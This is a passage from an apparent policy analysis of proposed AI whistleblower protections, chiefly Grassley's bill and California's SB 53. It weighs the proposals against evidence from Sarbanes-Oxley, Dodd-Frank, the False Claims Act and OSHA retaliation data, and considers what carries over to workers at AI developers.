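The texts may have attracted support because they were narrow. This fits California's slim bill, which covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, and only risks of more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also fits Cato, but not Grassley's bill, which covers almost every employer and has no casualty threshold, yet had sponsors from both parties the day it was introduced.

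Industry's initial silence also helped. Companies had little reason to fight the anonymous internal channels in SB 53's early drafts because, according to the bill's sponsors, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had some internal process. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, warned the 2024 Senate hearing about late opposition, saying he had watched industry lobbyists in California arrive "at the 11th hour" and turn well-intentioned language into something "meaningless".

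SB 53 partly followed that pattern a year later. Lawmakers amended the bill "to address opposition concerns" after the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had approved it 10 to 0, according to the committee's analysis. The bill contained much else by then, so those concerns may not have included the whistleblower clause. But in the final weeks legislators narrowed the clause to exclude most employees. Agreement on whistleblower protection survived industry pressure in California, though in a reduced form. Grassley's bill has not yet come close enough to passing to face the same pressure.

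Finally, supporters sometimes meant different things by the same words, most clearly by "protection." Ball said he meant protection from lawsuits after a disclosure. Kokotajlo agreed that the main question was whether an employee was breaking the law, and said of people who report, "They can still be fired." Grassley's bill has almost the opposite strengths. It gives a dismissed worker a detailed remedy but leaves unclear whether a company could sue someone for disclosing trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law.

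| Supporter | Text they backed | Dangers that break no law | Condition or complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassley | His own bill | Covered | Companies keep ordinary confidentiality |
| Sayidali and colleagues | Grassley's bill, with additions | Covered | Penalise silencing contracts; cover outside testers and equity |
| The Signals Network | Early SB 53; Grassley's bill | Covered | Protect as many people as possible |
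| Encode AI | Final SB 53; Grassley's bill | Covered, but only catastrophic ones in SB 53 | Limit who qualifies, to guard against misuse |
| Ball | The clause in SB 1047 | Covered if extreme | Private reports to government only |
| Obernolte | Grassley's wording in 2025; the June 2026 draft | Covered in 2025, not in 2026 | None stated for the change |
| Cato Institute | The June 2026 draft | Not covered | Narrow focus, to prevent abuse |

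Some of these differences are easy to resolve. Grassley's bill already meets Ball's condition in substance, since it protects reports inside the company or to the government but not to the press. Others require a choice, because a law cannot both protect as many people as possible, as The Signals Network wants, and limit who qualifies, as Encode AI accepted in California. Nor can it satisfy both Cato and the 22 groups on dangers that break no law.

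### What voters have said

The available polls of Americans that report results by party cover whistleblowers and AI separately. Marist conducted the closest poll on whistleblowers in September 2020 for Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that supports stronger protections. Marist interviewed 1,152 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to the outlet's *Marist Survey Results*.

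In response to one question, 44% of adults said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud. The figure was 56% among Democrats, 45% among independents and 27% among Republicans, according to Whistleblower Network News. The other Republicans did not necessarily oppose such laws, because a person can support a policy without it affecting their vote. In response to another question, 29% of adults said Congress should make stronger protection for corporate whistleblowers an immediate priority, and 53% said it should be a less urgent one.

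The poll came months after a whistleblower's complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment, which may have lowered Republican support. The poll covered fraud, which is already illegal, so it can't show what voters think of warnings about dangers that break no law.

On AI, the party difference is smaller and reversed. A Vanderbilt University poll found that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Republican voters therefore do not seem to share some Republican politicians' hostility to AI rules. A reasonable guess is that most voters in both parties would support protection for AI whistleblowers, but neither poll measured this.

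### Whistleblowers in place of rules

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who has represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, feared that politicians would protect whistleblowers to avoid regulating AI. She wrote in Bloomberg Tax in June 2025 that legislators had first tried this approach in the pandemic, when rules could not keep up with events and so Colorado protected workers who raised safety concerns. If governments did the same for AI, a few employees would become the only obstacle to an industry with more than $100 billion behind it. Alexander supported whistleblower protection and had testified for Colorado's AI bill, but she also wanted clear regulation.

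Her suspicion was reasonable at the time. Obernolte was sponsoring the House version of Grassley's bill while leading the push to override state AI laws. Bullock and Arnold themselves saw little chance that Congress would soon require safety tests or audits. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* used the same situation to argue for protection, warning that insiders might soon be "the only ones left" to expose risks to the public.

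Since then, SB 53 has grown from a whistleblower bill into a broader safety law, and the FRONTIER Act has kept the June draft's rules for developers but dropped its whistleblower clause.

Most advocates did not propose choosing between whistleblower protection and broader regulation. Winter and Bullock list whistleblower protection alongside reporting requirements and tests before release. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, called Grassley's bill a "missing piece" of a wider framework. Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to remain useful however much regulators learn by other means. They point out that the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, even though the securities industry is closely regulated.

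Alexander's point about the burden on individuals is harder to answer. Better rules would give employees more violations to report, but someone would still have to risk their career to report them. Without any rules, a worker who reports a dangerous but lawful model may reach an official who could alert legislators or question the company, but could not necessarily stop a release planned for the following week.

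The federal proposals of late 2026 would fill that gap by letting the government block dangerous models. But supporting whistleblower protection would then be a bigger commitment for people like Ball, who liked it partly because it gave the government information without giving it control. If a report could lead an agency to stop a product, a mistaken or malicious one could do far more damage, and sceptics would have better reason to insist on a narrow clause.

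## What earlier whistleblower laws achieved

Supporters of Grassley's bill assume that protecting workers brings useful information to the government at little cost. Finance and workplace safety have had whistleblower laws for decades, so researchers have been able to test that assumption there. They have found better evidence for paying whistleblowers than for protecting them.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

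The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of fraud, or breaches of SEC rules, to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. A fired employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can move the case to federal court if the Department hasn't decided it after another 180 days. The employee can win reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses, but gets no reward for reporting. Grassley's bill would use the same burdens of proof.

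The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added payments for whistleblowers. If someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must award them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the money for these awards comes entirely from sanctions on people and companies that broke securities law.

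The SEC pays a larger share to people who help its staff understand complicated transactions, and may do the same for those who used their company's internal channel. It pays a smaller share to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct. One whistleblower that year saved investigators a lot of time and won an award, but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

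Dodd-Frank also lets workers who have reported to the SEC sue their employer directly in federal court for double back pay. When the SEC implemented the Act, it added Rule 21F-17, which bans companies from impeding reports to the agency.

### What the SEC has received and paid

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). This was more than double the $60 million awarded the year before, but well below the totals Whistleblower Network News reported for fiscal 2024 ($255 million) and fiscal 2023 ($600 million). The total fell between 2024 and 2025 because awards were smaller on average, as the SEC made 47 awards in 2024 and 48 in 2025.

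The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of sanctions, so future awards will shrink if it brings fewer cases, however good the tips are. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reported that enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and monetary relief fell to about $1.1 billion.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The number of tips is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information the programme produces. Orrick (2026) reported a figure of 53,753 for fiscal 2025, which includes complaints and referrals of every kind.

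In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused them to 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. A refused claimant's tip may still have been true, because the SEC also refuses people whose tips its staff never used or who did not come forward voluntarily.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

These totals can't show how much fraud would have come to light without the laws. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales instead started with known frauds and asked who had exposed them. They collected shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. After they removed suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, 216 alleged frauds remained.

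For "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal and not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press made famous as the whistleblower.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%. The true figure for employees may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator who then got the credit.

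Dyck and colleagues also compared frauds exposed before and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. They found no evidence that the protection in Sarbanes-Oxley affected whistleblowing by employees, but the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The data on employees cover only about two years under the new law and a few dozen cases at most, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, this is the most direct test of a law like Grassley's, and it offers no evidence for the supporters' assumption.

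Financial rewards had a much clearer effect. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their staff can often use the False Claims Act. This law lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The researchers found no sign that employees in regulated industries generally exposed more fraud, which suggests that heavy regulation of healthcare doesn't explain the difference.

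### When losing a job costs less

Employee complaints trigger more than half of OSHA's workplace safety inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied what happened to these complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make it less costly to lose a job. Employees filed more safety complaints, and there were more violations and penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had substance. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This pattern fits the theory that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, though such companies may also have more hazards to report.

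This is the best evidence for the supporters' assumption, but it concerns unemployment benefits rather than a whistleblower law. A worker can usually collect benefits within weeks of losing a job, without proving that the employer retaliated. A worker who relies on an anti-retaliation law has to win a case or negotiate a settlement first. Such a law may therefore reassure people much less than benefits do, even if it promises more money.

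### Whether awards attract weak claims

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests critics' expectation that awards attract disgruntled employees with baseless allegations. It examines 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Appeals courts in three parts of the country had issued rulings that increased what a whistleblower could expect to earn. A 2002 ruling, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint. The paper compares the lower courts bound by these rulings with other courts, before and after each ruling.

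The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated suits for 36.5% longer, and the share it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If most of the extra suits had been baseless, the Department would probably have rejected them quickly, and a smaller share would have settled. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first.

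These results make a large increase in worthless claims unlikely, but they don't quite prove that the extra suits were sound. Investigations can take longer because there are more of them, and the risk of larger damages can push a company to settle even a weak suit. Fewer than 30% of all the suits led to a settlement, so companies and officials spent time on many unsuccessful allegations. But Dyck and colleagues found a lower share of frivolous shareholder suits in healthcare than in other industries, which also counts against the critics.

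Awards may also lead companies to behave better because their employees might report misconduct, a benefit that a count of lawsuits would not capture. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who found that whistleblower incentives can help deter fraud.

### Why so few retaliation complaints succeed

The Labor Department rarely finds in favour of a worker who complains of retaliation. OSHA handles these complaints for the Department, and the table shows the outcomes it recorded in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Grassley's bill would use the aviation law's procedure.

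| Law | Outcomes recorded | Merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| Aviation law | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | 12,957 | 1% | 27% | 54% | 19% | 0% |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 1% | 24% | 57% | 16% | 2% |

The results were much the same in earlier years. Safety News Alert reported that OSHA found merit in 2% of complaints between 2005 and 2014, while workers settled 22% and lost or withdrew 74%.

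The 1% rate of merit findings leaves out most of the workers who got something. A company that expects to lose has good reason to settle before investigators reach a finding, so the strongest complaints may never receive one. Counting settlements, about one Sarbanes-Oxley complaint in five ended well for the worker. That share may overstate workers' success, since a company may pay a small sum to end a weak claim. The 11% of workers who moved to federal court may have won or lost there.

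Many of the dismissed complaints were probably weak. Workers can file them without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer, and some people mistake an ordinary firing for retaliation. But the Department also dismisses complaints for reasons unrelated to their truth, such as the worker missing a deadline or, in many early Sarbanes-Oxley cases, working for a subsidiary.

Poor investigations are another possible cause. The Labor Department's inspector general examined cases from the 12 months to October 2009 and found that about 80% of investigations lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. OSHA had found merit in only 2% of the cases. Because so many investigations were incomplete, a dismissal is weak evidence about whether the employer retaliated.

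That audit is old, but the workload has since grown. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, and that OSHA docketed 3,352 complaints in 2025. That is about 29 new complaints per employee, up from 22 in 2023. The Department has proposed moving 38 of these employees to a new office that would handle complaints under every law except the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Complaints under Grassley's bill would presumably go to that office too.

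### A report as a shield against dismissal

Cato and other sceptics worry that poor performers will make reports to avoid being fired. The heavy burden of proof that Sarbanes-Oxley places on employers makes this tactic possible. A company that recorded the poor work before the report can probably meet that burden, but one whose managers put off raising the problem with the employee may not be able to.

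Sarbanes-Oxley has not produced the large number of complaints we would expect if many employees did this. OSHA docketed an average of 114 a year between fiscal 2018 and 2023, for all the public companies in the country. Assuming about 4,000 companies, each would face a complaint about once every 35 years.

These figures help to test the argument that even an optimist about AI should support protection. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the optimist could accept up to $300,000 a year in weak claims, or three claims every five years at $500,000 each. At the Sarbanes-Oxley rate, a dozen AI developers would together face a complaint about every three years. If the 58% of complaints that OSHA dismisses were all weak, the developers would face a weak one about every five years, so the rate could triple before the optimist had reason to oppose the law. But the rate might well be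 higher at AI companies, because staff with millions of dollars in equity have more to gain from a claim.

Complaint figures also leave out cases where a manager keeps a poor performer for fear of a lawsuit. Nobody files a complaint in these cases, and no official statistic records the cost to the company. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens, so sceptics may be right that it is a real cost.

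Dyck and colleagues came closest to answering the question. They found wrongful-dismissal suits in 29% of the cases where they knew the employee's name, but could not tell whether companies had fired these people for reporting internally or whether the employees had gone public in revenge for being fired. Even reports made out of revenge could still be useful to the public, since most of the alleged frauds were serious enough to cost the companies at least $3 million.

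### What carries over to AI developers

There is good evidence for the supporters' claim that insiders learn of problems first. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information raised a person's or group's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points. Employees come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. A safety tester at an AI company likewise sees evaluation results before the company releases the model or tells anyone outside about it.

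Grassley's bill is less certain to persuade the tester to speak. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, it offers protection without awards, and the clearest increases in reporting came from awards. The bill provides double back pay, but only to workers who win. Suppose the tester lost $450,000 in salary, could recover $900,000, and had the one-in-five chance of a good outcome that Sarbanes-Oxley complaints have had. Even if every good outcome brought the full amount, the expected payment would be only $180,000. The tester would need at least a one-in-two chance to break even on average. Reinstatement and the company's fear of publicity might improve the tester's prospects, while legal fees and lost equity would worsen them.

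Congress could not simply add SEC-style awards to the bill's protection for reports of danger. The SEC pays whistleblowers a percentage of the sanctions it collects, but a company that releases a dangerous model without breaking any law owes no sanction. Congress would have to pay for such reports from another source and decide how much a warning is worth. Offering awards only for reports of violations would be simpler, but it would give staff more reason to report broken rules than unregulated dangers.

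The lack of rules also limits what an agency can do with a report. When an employee complains about an unguarded machine, OSHA can inspect the workplace and fine the employer, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos could count the resulting penalties. No federal agency has comparable safety rules for AI models. This may discourage people from reporting. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often hesitate because they are unsure whether regulators will investigate, fear retaliation, or don't know that a reporting programme exists. A law against retaliation addresses only the second of these reasons. State laws such as SB 53 have begun to provide rules, and the federal bills of late 2026 would add more.

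Whistleblowers at AI companies may also have more to lose. Dey and colleagues found that people who sued under the False Claims Act earned about 8.6% less in the long term, or $6,500 a year, but could expect a reward of about $140,000. The researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so they would have missed a fall in pay that did not make someone move. They also traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site. The average whistleblower found a new job within about a year, and 52% of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. About eight years after the lawsuit, 42% worked in a different industry.

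An accountant can move to another industry and remain an accountant, but a specialist in testing frontier models has only a handful of possible employers, many of which share investors, partners and former colleagues. If those companies quietly refused to hire the specialist, he or she could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and would find it hard to prove retaliation. But because such specialists are scarce, a competitor may want one badly enough to overlook the report. Dean Ball relied on this scarcity when he guessed that companies could not do without their most important staff. It probably protects a famous researcher better than a junior tester.

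Finally, someone in government has to understand a whistleblower's report. The Justice Department investigates False Claims Act suits with the allegedly defrauded agency, which knows its own programmes. Even so, most suits stay sealed for about two years while officials investigate. An AI company may have replaced the model several times by then. Grassley's bill would let workers report to any federal regulator or member of Congress, but it does not name a body with the staff and computing power to repeat a dangerous-capability test.

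The Labor Department would face a smaller version of the same problem. It would have to decide whether the worker had good reason to think a model was dangerous, but not whether the model actually was. Its investigators mostly handle complaints about workplace safety, and would need outside help to judge whether a particular jailbreak would have alarmed a reasonable tester.

Whistleblowers can supply some of this expertise. In one case from fiscal 2025, the SEC paid about $12 million to a group of whistleblowers who had met with its enforcement staff many times and given them leads they relied on heavily. An AI tester could explain an evaluation to officials in the same way, but the officials would still need their own expert to judge whether the tester was right.
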